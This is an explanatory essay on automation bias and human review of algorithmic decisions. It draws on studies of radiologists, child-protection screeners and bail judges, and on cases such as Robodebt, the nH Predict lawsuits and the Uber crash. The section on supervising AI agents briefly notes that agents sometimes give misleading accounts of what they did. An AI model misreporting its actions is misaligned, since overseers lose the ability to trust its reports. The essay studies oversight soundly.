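A doctor who has kept all her skill may still not use it once she sees the software's recommendation. Many laws rely on a person to review automated decisions, but the review is useful only if the reviewer sometimes disagrees with the software for good reasons.

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to make two kinds of error. In a commission error, she follows wrong advice despite evidence that contradicts it. For example, the officer might suspend a claimant because the benefits tool printed "suspend", even though his file contains a letter from a hospital. In an omission error, she misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. If the tool also flags duplicate claims, she might overlook an obvious duplicate that it failed to mark.

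### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors in "Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?" (1999). Eighty students did a simulated flying task in which they watched gauges and responded to events. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid was usually right, and the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it facing the same events. When the aid gave advice that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

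Experts might do better than students in a laboratory, who have little at stake and no professional training. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this in "Automation Bias in Mammography" (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious breast X-rays looked, using the standard scale, and gave them suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. After ten practice images with correct suggestions, the radiologists rated 40 more, 12 of which came with wrong suggestions.

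| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The comparison doesn't show how often the same radiologists would have been right with no suggestion, so wrong advice may not explain the whole gap.

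In a 2023 pilot study, Michael Bernstein and colleagues compared how six radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI. When the AI wrongly reported an abnormal X-ray as normal, the radiologists missed the problem in about 33% of readings, compared with about 3% without AI. They made fewer such mistakes if they believed that the AI's result would be deleted instead of kept in the patient's file. Trust in the AI alone would not explain that difference, so the radiologists may have deferred partly because they worried about having to justify a disagreement.

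### Call screeners who departed from the score

Experiments with planted errors may exaggerate the problem, because the participants have no real patients and often have little besides the advice to go on. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, had an unusual chance to study experienced staff in their own jobs. Call screeners at the child abuse and neglect hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which families an investigator should visit. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records to score each call from 1 to 20, based on the chance that a child will be reported again or go into care. If the predicted risk of going into care is 18 or more, the screen labels the call a mandatory investigation, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

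A technical fault then fed the tool wrong inputs, often zeros, for some families. The researchers recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Screeners investigated 66% of all calls that carried the mandatory label, but 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They coped better with scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. Investigators later offered services to more than half of the families they visited whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other families in that range, which suggests that the screeners had chosen well.

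The screeners did take the tool into account. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the calls that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71%. They seem to have treated the score as one piece of evidence among several.

The study is less reassuring about other kinds of mistake. The fault affected the score but not the records behind it, which the screeners could still open, and they had also heard the call. They could correct a miscalculated score without noticing the fault. A correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a particular child, and this comparison can't show whether screeners recognise that. The screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well.

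A randomised trial in another American county provides stronger evidence. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together*, studied teams of about five social workers who met each morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random selection of families, the team could consult a score for the chance that a child would enter foster care within two years. Using the score was optional, but the teams consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available. Children in the families with available scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group, although the teams investigated the same share of families in both groups.

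The teams did not achieve this by investigating more of the children with high scores. Their notes suggest that the score drew their attention to information it left out, such as who was living in the home and what had changed since the last report. An old record of neglect might matter less, for instance, if the parent responsible had moved away. The benefits came mostly in complicated cases, including those where the workers had written that they were unsure.

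Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams did better than the score alone would have. This result is weaker, because legal and practical obstacles kept the researchers from letting the score alone decide for a group of families, so they had to calculate what would have happened. The teams also had advantages that many reviewers lack. They could argue with each other, they had information that the score didn't use, and they understood roughly what went into the score. An officer who works alone from the same file as the software lacks the first two advantages, though he or she may have the third.

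### Choosing which advice to follow

A reviewer who sometimes rejects advice may do so for bad reasons. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice when it matches a stereotype about the person it concerns. In three Dutch experiments, participants read a prediction that other evidence contradicted. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

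In the experiment with 904 members of the public, people followed the prediction more readily when it fitted a stereotype about an ethnic group, whoever had supposedly made it. The 1,345 civil servants in another experiment showed no such pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants were on their guard because a scandal had just broken over the Dutch tax authorities' use of an algorithm that took nationality into account. If so, their fairness might fade as they forgot the scandal. But the civil servants differed from the public in other ways, and we can't tell from the experiments which difference mattered.

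Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias in their three experiments, but they used a narrower test than Skitka and her colleagues did. They asked whether people follow an algorithm more than they follow a human expert who gives the same advice. Someone who deferred to both equally would show no automation bias on this test.

Judges may also follow a recommendation because it protects them. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received an explicit recommendation in only some cases. In borderline cases, recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. McKay (2025), in *Who decides*, an account of the research for general readers, stresses that the recommendations changed decisions even when the predicted risk stayed the same. Albright thinks recommendations may reduce the harm that a mistake does to judges, who can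 point to the recommendation if a defendant they released commits a crime.

If this is right, some people who appear to show automation bias are still thinking for themselves. A judge might assess the defendant the same way she did before but be more willing to act on her assessment, because she can now point to the algorithm if she is criticized. Teaching her about the limits of algorithms would probably change little.

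### When overruling the machine makes things worse

A reviewer can catch most of a tool's errors and still do harm, because she may also reject good advice. Suppose a tool is wrong about 100 files in 1,000. An officer catches 60 of these errors but also overrules 10% of the 900 correct recommendations. She has removed 60 mistakes and added 90. In general, she improves on the tool only if:

error rate × share of errors she catches > (1 − error rate) × share of correct recommendations she overrules

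If she overruled only 5% of the correct recommendations, she would add 45 mistakes, and the department would end up with 15 fewer mistakes than without her review. But if the department then bought a better tool, which was wrong about only 20 files in 1,000, she would remove 12 mistakes and add 49. With the same habits, she would now leave the department with 37 more mistakes than the tool would make alone.

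Most of the bail judges in one large American city appear to be in this position. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, so that a judge would not look worse just for being lenient. Like the New York researchers, they used differences between judges with similar cases to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released.

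About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% would have done at least as well by tossing a coin. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%.

The better and weaker judges overruled the algorithm about equally often for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seemed to differ in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. The two groups had similar lengths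 of experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The objection that judges have other aims is weaker here, because the law required them to consider only the risk of missed hearings and new arrests. But the results don't easily apply to decisions without a measurable outcome, like the benefits officer's.

### People and machines together

If the same pattern held more widely, adding a person to a good algorithm would often make its decisions worse. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments in "When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful" (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The shortfall was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations.

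The average combines opposite results. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds from photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Across the experiments, people and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, and to be less accurate than the AI alone when the AI was better. This may be because people who know a task well can also tell when to trust advice about it.

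The kind of task mattered too. In decision tasks, where people chose between given options, people and machines together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27 standard deviations. In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, they did better by 0.19, but only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks, and the gain could be due to chance. One possible reason for the difference is that people can divide creative work with a machine. A writer might choose the argument and let a program draft the paragraphs, whereas someone who reviews a decision has to repeat work the machine has already done.

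The experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so most tested weaker systems than those now available. If the pattern holds, reviewers will improve accuracy in fewer decision tasks as systems get better. Reviewers with information of their own could be an exception, as the child-protection teams were.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills, court rulings and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

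Green first claims that people cannot do what these policies require of them. An organization can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a token reviewer. Giving reviewers real discretion doesn't solve the problem, because people often follow bad advice and overrule good advice. Police officers in London, for example, judged the matches of a live facial-recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Under the "meaningful" policies, reviewers are supposed to understand the system and weigh all the relevant information. But he cites studies in which explanations made people more likely to trust wrong recommendations, and others in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check.

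Green also sees a contradiction when an agency buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to check its predictions. He sees another in the Loomis ruling, since a score that cannot change any decisions isn't worth having.

His second claim is that the policies do harm by creating a false sense of security. A promise of human review can lead the public to accept a tool that the agency should never have bought. It also shifts responsibility from the people who chose the tool to the official who used it. In his view, better reviewers would not solve this problem, because effective checking only makes it harder to oppose a tool that is unjust even when it works.

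Green does not want to leave decisions to software. He proposes requiring an agency to justify its plans in a written report before it uses an algorithm. He would forbid some uses however accurate the tool was, and he mentions police facial recognition as one that many critics want to ban. For other uses, people's role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in tests.

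| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides all or most of it | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

An agency that wanted officials to work with an algorithm would have to show by experiment that they could use it well. It would test members of the public first and then the officials, and keep monitoring the officials after the tool came into use. The public or an elected body would then review the agency's report before the tool was adopted, and could reject the plan. One model for this process is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance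 technology. Under this system, the benefits department would have had to test its officers with the score before buying the tool, and the need to weigh "good reasons" would have counted against automating the decision.

The child-protection trial seriously weakens the broad version of the first claim. Green had mentioned the Allegheny study as an exception, but the trial had a control group and measured harm to children, and its workers improved their decisions without simply obeying the score. The trial is also the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to produce, so it supports his proposed remedy even though it weakens his account of the problem.

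Gaube and colleagues reply more generally that oversight fails easily but can be designed to work. On this view, the failures of reviewers who had no time, training or way to intervene show only that those conditions were bad. That doesn't explain every failure, because many of the judges who overruled the algorithm badly had full authority to decide. Gaube and colleagues also accept that effective oversight may be impossible in some settings.

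Institutional review also depends on people judging algorithms. A councillor who reads a supplier's test results may be as impressed by them as an officer is by a score. She does have months to decide, can listen to critics, and can look at the results of thousands of cases together. That should help her keep out a bad tool, but she will never learn that a particular claimant's bus route was cut. Someone still has to decide the cases, and in most of Green's table, people do that work.

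### Changing how people review

In "To Trust or to Think" (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three forms of cognitive forcing in an experiment where 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from an AI. Some had to record their own choice first, some had to wait for the advice, and some saw it only if they asked. These people followed wrong advice less often than those who saw the advice and an explanation immediately, though they still followed some of it. They tended to dislike the designs that helped them most. People who enjoy mental effort benefited more, which is a drawback if the aim is to help the reviewers least inclined to think.

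Recording an answer first may make people more stubborn without making them more discerning. In "Who Goes First?" (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and his colleagues tested the method on 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to answer before seeing the AI's findings agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Whether this helps depends on the calculation above, and with a very accurate tool it could easily do harm.

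Even so, recording a decision before the score appears has an advantage that accuracy figures don't measure. The officer has to form her own view, and the department has a record of every case in which the score changed her mind. An auditor could then check whether she gave a reason for the change.

The 2024 meta-analysis found no clear benefit from adding explanations. The Allegheny tool displayed only a number. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that a list of the inputs might have helped screeners spot the incorrect zeros, or might have led them to trust the list and stop opening the original records.

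Another possible remedy is to make reviewers answer for their decisions. This has reduced automation bias in some laboratory research, but the form of accountability seems to matter. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges who faced re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and missed hearings and new arrests hardly changed. Voters are likely to hear about a released defendant who commits a crime, but not about one whom a judge jailed needlessly, so an election may reward caution more than good judgment.

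### When the output is long and fast

These remedies depend on a reviewer being able to examine each output properly. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues had small groups of psychologists and computer scientists review an AI system's marking of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, less than 15 seconds for each. They often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistake the AI tended to make, or to concentrate on borderline marks. The workshops were meant to gather ideas for better software, so they don't show that these approaches catch more errors.

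Mitchell and colleagues point out that a person supervising an AI agent has to follow its plan, the tools it chooses and the results it gets, while the agent generates all this faster than she can read it. Agents also often stop to ask for permission. After dozens of harmless requests, people tend to approve the next one without paying attention, which is known as approval fatigue. Even some experienced software developers take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do or assuming that code is correct because it passed automated tests.

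A person supervising an agent can make both errors of automation bias. She makes a commission error if she approves a harmful action because the agent proposed it, and an omission error if she misses a harmful action because the agent never asked about it. Reading every request carefully would not prevent the omission error. Reading the agent's final report may not help either, because agents sometimes give misleading accounts of what they did.

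Even an attentive supervisor is more likely to miss a serious mistake when a task is long. Suppose each action an agent takes has a 1% chance of being a serious mistake, and she catches 80% of such mistakes. Each action then has a 0.2% chance of being a serious mistake that she misses. If the agent takes 100 actions, and the mistakes are independent of each other, the chance that she misses at least one is about 18%. Approval fatigue would make that chance higher.

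A person therefore can't realistically judge everything a busy agent does, but she may be able to judge the parts that matter most. The benefits department could let an agent collect documents and draft letters but prevent it from stopping anyone's payment. The officer would then spend her time on the suspensions and check only a sample of the rest. This would preserve more judgment than asking her to approve every step. But somebody must know in advance which steps are dangerous, and a document the agent failed to collect could still lead her to suspend the wrong person. A second AI system could look for such gaps, but she would then have to decide how far to trust it.

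### What would settle the question

These studies disagree partly because they make different comparisons. The Allegheny researchers compared faulty scores with correct ones, the bail researchers compared judges with an algorithm working alone, and the child-protection trial compared teams with and without a tool. A tool could improve people's decisions even if they would do better still by always following it.

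A stronger study would make all the comparisons on the same cases. Researchers could take old cases with known outcomes and randomly assign them to people alone, the tool alone, people who see the tool's advice first, and people who record their own answer before seeing the advice. They would need to count the errors reviewers caught separately from the good advice they rejected. The tool should be wrong about as often as it is in real use, because someone who sees an error in every third case will be more alert than someone who sees one a month. The researchers should also vary the time allowed and include staff who have never worked without the tool.

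A reviewer can exercise judgment and still make a decision worse, so testing whether reviewers improve decisions would not show whether they are judging at all. To find that out, researchers could give two groups of officers the same file and score, but add to one group's copy a relevant fact that the tool does not use, such as a cancelled bus route. If both groups suspended the claimant equally often, the officers would probably be passing on the score, however carefully they had read the file. If the fact changed their decisions and they mentioned it in their reasons, they would still be judging. A harder version of the test would leave the fact out of the file, so officers could learn it only by telephoning the claimant.

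## What happens to time, authority and responsibility in organisations

An officer can telephone the claimant only if her managers give her the time, and the call helps only if she has the authority to act on what she hears. Spaulding's argument implies that automation tends to take away this time and authority, even from people who have kept their skill. Most of the evidence comes from official inquiries and lawsuits. It is detailed, but it concerns organisations that got into trouble, so it can't show how often automation has this effect.

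### Robodebt

From 2015, the Australian government used an automated scheme, which critics called Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it believed people should not have received. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by former judge Catherine Holmes, investigated it for ten months.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, had claimants' declared fortnightly earnings, while the tax office had totals from employers, often for a whole year. Robodebt compared the two, and if they differed and the claimant did not explain why, it usually divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights and treated the result as the claimant's income for each one.

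Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next 13 on benefit with no earnings. She declares everything correctly, and her employer reports A$26,000 for the year. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights, including those when she earned nothing. If the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200, an income of A$1,000 would entitle her to only A$200. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of A$400 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit. That makes a debt of A$5,200, to which the department could add a 10% penalty, although she owed nothing.

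Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the commission, explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that many people on benefits don't have a steady income. Students are one example, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

### The checks that the department removed

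For years the department had compared its records with the tax office's, but it had used a mismatch only as a reason to look further. According to the commission's overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. An officer read the file, contacted the claimant and, if necessary, required the employer to supply exact payment records before raising any debt.

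Under Robodebt, the department accepted the employer's total unless the claimant disproved it. It wanted to handle most cases online with as little staff time as possible, so it left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters and told officers to direct claimants to the website. After the full launch in September 2016, it sent 20,000 letters a week, which equalled the number of files its officers used to review in a year.

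The burden of proof moved to people who were badly placed to meet it. They had to document earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had gone out of business. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department could have demanded the records itself.

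Failing to reply also counted against claimants, even if they had moved house and never received the letter. Others replied and still ended up with a false debt. The woman in the example might have logged on and confirmed the figure of A$26,000, because it was correct. Nobody would have warned her that the system would now spread it across the year. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online scheme. The notices didn't explain the calculation, so the mistake was hard to find.

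A long-serving Centrelink worker told a journalist in January 2017 that her colleagues had warned the department about incorrect debts. According to extracts in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the minister, Alan Tudge, dictated a reply within 15 minutes of hearing about her, but it did not address the incorrect debts. A whistleblower's summary also alleged that officers were "not allowed to check the results" against evidence the department already held. The department publicly called the whistleblower's claims incorrect, but it had introduced a manual check, which the commission took as tacit confirmation that some of the concerns were valid.

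These officers evidently still had their skill, since they could see what was wrong, but they lacked the authority to correct it. Retraining them would therefore have achieved very little. Their case is the clearest support in the report for treating the conditions for judgment separately from skill.

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard challenges to government decisions, also failed to stop the scheme. Its members cancelled individual debts because averaging alone could not prove them, but the department corrected only those cases and kept averaging other people's income. The department stopped raising debts solely from the tax data in November 2019, shortly before the Federal Court declared that averaged income was not enough to establish a debt.

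The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* counts more than 500,000 victims. The commission also knew of several people who had died by suicide after the department pursued them for alleged debts. Officials may have reviewed those cases individually, but neither of the responsible departments reviewed the whole scheme in response to the deaths.

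### The machine or the policy

Robodebt relied on simple division that a clerk could have done by hand. In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun observes that it was not technically an AI system. People chose to use it despite warnings. In 2014, government lawyers had advised that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income. The proposal to Cabinet the following year didn't mention income averaging and falsely claimed that officials would assess income the same way as before. Officials later misled the Ombudsman investigating the scheme.

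The department tried a manual version in 2015, in which staff did the processing but still relied on the tax office's totals if a claimant didn't respond. The policy could therefore produce false debts without automation.

Automation allowed the department to apply the policy to far more people. If a proper review takes two hours, about two dozen full-time officers could review 20,000 files in a year, but reviewing 20,000 a week would take more than a thousand. The expected savings depended on not employing the extra officers. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* reports that the commission considered the decision to remove human intervention a key factor in the harm.

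So the department used automation to remove human review deliberately, rather than letting review decline through carelessness. This fits Braverman's and Sadowski's accounts of employers removing judgment on purpose, although the commission's evidence points more to a desire for savings than to a desire to control staff. The savings fell short because the online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to answer enquiries.

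Robodebt is strong evidence that an organisation can use automation to remove the conditions for judgment, but it does little to show that automation removes them by itself. It also isn't a fair test of good statistical decisions, because the department expanded the scheme without properly evaluating its pilot. Meehl would have wanted to compare the formula with the officers before anyone relied on it. But even a more accurate system under the same rules would have made some mistakes, and officers would have been no better able to correct them.

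### The nH Predict lawsuits

American courts are considering whether an insurer took similar authority away from clinicians. Under Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide older Americans with their Medicare benefits. A patient who leaves hospital may need several weeks in a nursing home. nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary naviHealth, estimates how long that stay should last by comparing the patient with earlier patients.

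Patients and the families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. They allege that the company used the tool to stop paying for care against the advice of patients' doctors, and that it disciplined employees who departed from the predictions. A similar lawsuit against another insurer, Humana, followed in December. If the allegation about discipline is true, a reviewer with years of clinical training could have risked her job by relying on that training instead of the predictions.

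The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and that more than 90% of the denials they appealed were reversed. At those rates, about 20 of every 10,000 patients would appeal and at least 18 of them would win. We could infer very little from this about the other 9,980, because patients with strong cases may have been more likely to appeal. But the figures would suggest that the company could make many mistakes without having to correct them.

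UnitedHealth has said nH Predict helps plan patients' care and does not make coverage decisions. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denies most of the allegations. The company admits that Gene Lokken, one of the patients, entered hospital in May 2022 with records showing a fractured leg and ankle, that he had physical therapy in July, and that it didn't cover the services he received after it denied coverage. These admissions don't establish that the tool caused the denial.

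The judge, John Tunheim, dismissed most of the claims in February 2025. He found that federal Medicare law overrode several claims under state law, but he allowed claims for breach of contract to continue, according to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). Chipman and Graham (2026) explain in *AI in insurance coverage decisions* that the contract matters because the plan's documents stated that clinicians would make coverage decisions. The question is therefore whether UnitedHealth kept that promise, which it could have broken even if its tool was very accurate.

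In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents (ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*). They include records about whether the company designed the nH Predict tool to override doctors' clinical judgment (Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*). In September the court gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. The court has not certified the case as a class action or decided whether nH Predict determined anyone's coverage.

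The documents may provide unusually good evidence of how much authority clinicians had. If they often departed from the prediction and kept patients in care without being penalised, the allegation would look much weaker. Even if the plaintiffs win, a contract protects human judgment only while its terms promise it. An insurer might try to avoid the next lawsuit by removing that promise from its plan documents, as far as Medicare's rules allow.

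### Who takes the blame

People may remain responsible for a decision after losing most of their control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

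In March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Uber had not designed the system to allow for pedestrians away from crossings. The company had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the computer was driving, and relied on the operator to brake in an emergency. A few months before the crash, it had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

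The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking down at a phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety procedures and poor supervision of operators as contributing factors. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

The case only partly fits Elish's description, because an attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash. Vasquez had some control and failed to use it. But Uber had given one person the tedious job of watching a machine that rarely required intervention, even though research on automation had long shown that people do this badly. Calling her a moral crumple zone draws attention to the people who designed her job and faced no charges, though it doesn't make her innocent.

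Powerful people can also distance themselves from questionable acts by blaming software, which *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021) calls agency laundering. A manager might tell a claimant that "the system" suspended her payment, although he chose the cutoff. The book distinguishes this from a responsibility gap, where a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible. Robodebt had no such gap, since Holmes could trace the scheme through briefing papers, signatures and legal advice, and a sealed chapter of her report recommended referring individuals for civil and criminal prosecution. But tracing it took a royal commission with more than 958,000 government documents, and a claimant with a debt notice had no comparable way to find out who was responsible.

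### Whether restricted staff behave worse

An officer who can't change a decision may also stop feeling responsible for it. Jolly, Dunlop and colleagues (2025) tested this in *It's not my responsibility*, using two simulated jobs in which people worked with an automated decision system. The system left some participants considerable freedom to decide and restricted the freedom of others.

In the first experiment, with 276 people, those with less freedom more often acted unethically by disadvantaging customers to benefit the company. In the second, with 256 people, those with less freedom felt less personally responsible for the harm their decisions caused and shifted responsibility to an authority, which could be a person or the technology itself.

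This is good evidence that how an employer sets up a system can affect conduct without anyone losing a skill. But both groups used automation, so the difference came from the restriction. A strict supervisor with a paper rulebook might have had the same effect. The participants also had no real customers. An officer may feel more responsible if she has met the family she is cutting off, or less if she sees only file numbers.

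The people who give a machine its instructions may feel less responsible as well. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes experiments in which people either reported a result themselves or had AI report it. Even when they had to give the AI explicit rules, only about 75% behaved honestly, a lower share than when they reported the result themselves. Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, said that AI creates "a convenient moral distance between people and their actions". If this also happens at work, a department's officers could blame the software, and its managers could feel that the software did something they would not have done themselves.

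*Algorithms as partners in crime* offers a possible remedy. In its online experiments, people who could correct a machine's bad decisions tended to take advantage of those decisions instead. When a machine could correct their own decisions, people behaved much as they did when another person could. The paper therefore favours having a person decide and a machine check the decision. The benefits officer would still need time to make her telephone call. She would make her own decision from the call and the file, and the software would then warn her if it looked inconsistent with similar cases.

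### Lasting damage to institutions

The legal scholars Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey make a much broader claim in "How AI Destroys Institutions" (2026). They argue that courts, universities and the press work because people in them share knowledge, challenge each other and answer for what they do. In their view, AI systems erode expertise, cut decision-making short and isolate people from each other. For example, a reporter who is unsure whether a story is fair might ask an editor, who might object or bring in a lawyer. If the reporter asks a chatbot instead, the editor may never learn of the doubt.

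This explains how an organisation could lose judgment even if every member kept their own. But Hartzog and Silbey argue mainly from how AI systems are built, and their conclusion that current systems are likely to destroy these institutions is stronger than the evidence supports. The child-protection teams that Grimon and Mills studied discussed the score together and seem to have made better decisions because of it. In Robodebt, the Ombudsman and other official bodies failed to stop the scheme largely because officials deceived them or ignored their rulings, and officials can do both without software.

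Withdrawing an AI system may not undo the damage. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) uses "capability debris" for the human expertise and judgment that an organisation loses by adopting AI and does not automatically regain when it switches the AI off. Skilled staff may have left, and those who stayed may have lost confidence in their own decisions. Frimpong distinguishes this from "procedural debris", the forms and routines that remain after the system is gone. If the benefits department scrapped its score but kept the five-minute limit, a newly hired expert would still have no time to phone anyone.

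The idea is plausible, but Frimpong's two cases don't establish it. One is a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned after finding it was biased against women. Frimpong acknowledges that no public evidence shows how the tool affected recruiters' judgment. The other is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. The evidence from that case is much stronger for lasting debt, distrust and slow compensation than for lost expertise. The accountants who forgot routine tasks after years of automation are more direct evidence, though they worked for a single firm.

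Robodebt may be a practical example of the same problem. The department could recruit temporary staff fairly quickly when its website failed, but they would not have had the experience of officers who had spent years investigating such files. The commission later recommended exploring an internal college to train staff. This fits Frimpong's account, although a department might need better training even if automation had not damaged its expertise.

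### Bureaucracy before AI

Organisations could remove these conditions long before they had AI. Call centres gave their staff scripts, police forces set arrest quotas, and officials signed papers they had not read. During the American foreclosure crisis, Jeffrey Stephan of the lender GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month. In a month of 22 eight-hour days, that leaves roughly one minute for each. Journalists called the practice "robo-signing", although people signed the documents.

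*When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out that bureaucratic rules, which limit officials' freedom, also arose partly to protect people from arbitrary or inconsistent officials. A claimant who meets a hostile officer may be glad that the officer has to follow a script. On this view, it is unfair to compare an automated office with an imaginary one where every officer has an hour for each case and uses it well.

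This is a strong objection to any claim that AI created the problem. It also limits what can be learned about software from Robodebt and the nH Predict lawsuits, because neither provides a comparison with similar organisations that wanted the same savings but did not automate.

Automation may still make the old problem worse. The same chapter describes an American system for deciding how much home care people needed. One question was whether the person had any foot problems, and an assessor entered "no" for someone whose foot had been amputated. A paper form could be just as badly designed, but an official could notice a comment in the margin and ignore the box. Software with no field for the comment can't take it into account. Clerks can also slow down, complain or refuse when managers ask them to do something absurd 20,000 times a week. With fewer clerks, managers are less likely to meet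 that resistance.

### Time and authority

A minimum time per case is the simplest remedy, but it works only if the department limits the number of cases or hires more staff. If a disputed debt takes an officer two hours, 100 officers working 37 hours a week can decide at most 1,850 cases a week. The department could use software to find the strongest cases, much as it did before Robodebt. A rigid minimum could also waste time on easy cases, so managers might do better to guarantee time for any case where the claimant or the officer raises a doubt. Legal rules on human involvement generally require reviewers to have competence or authority but do not set a minimum time for review.

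Officers also need protection when they override a recommendation. A department that demands written reasons only for disagreement makes it easier to agree. It could require a short reason for both, and forbid managers from punishing an officer merely for having a high override rate. It should still check whether the officer's overrides were good, since bail judges with full authority often made worse decisions than the algorithm.

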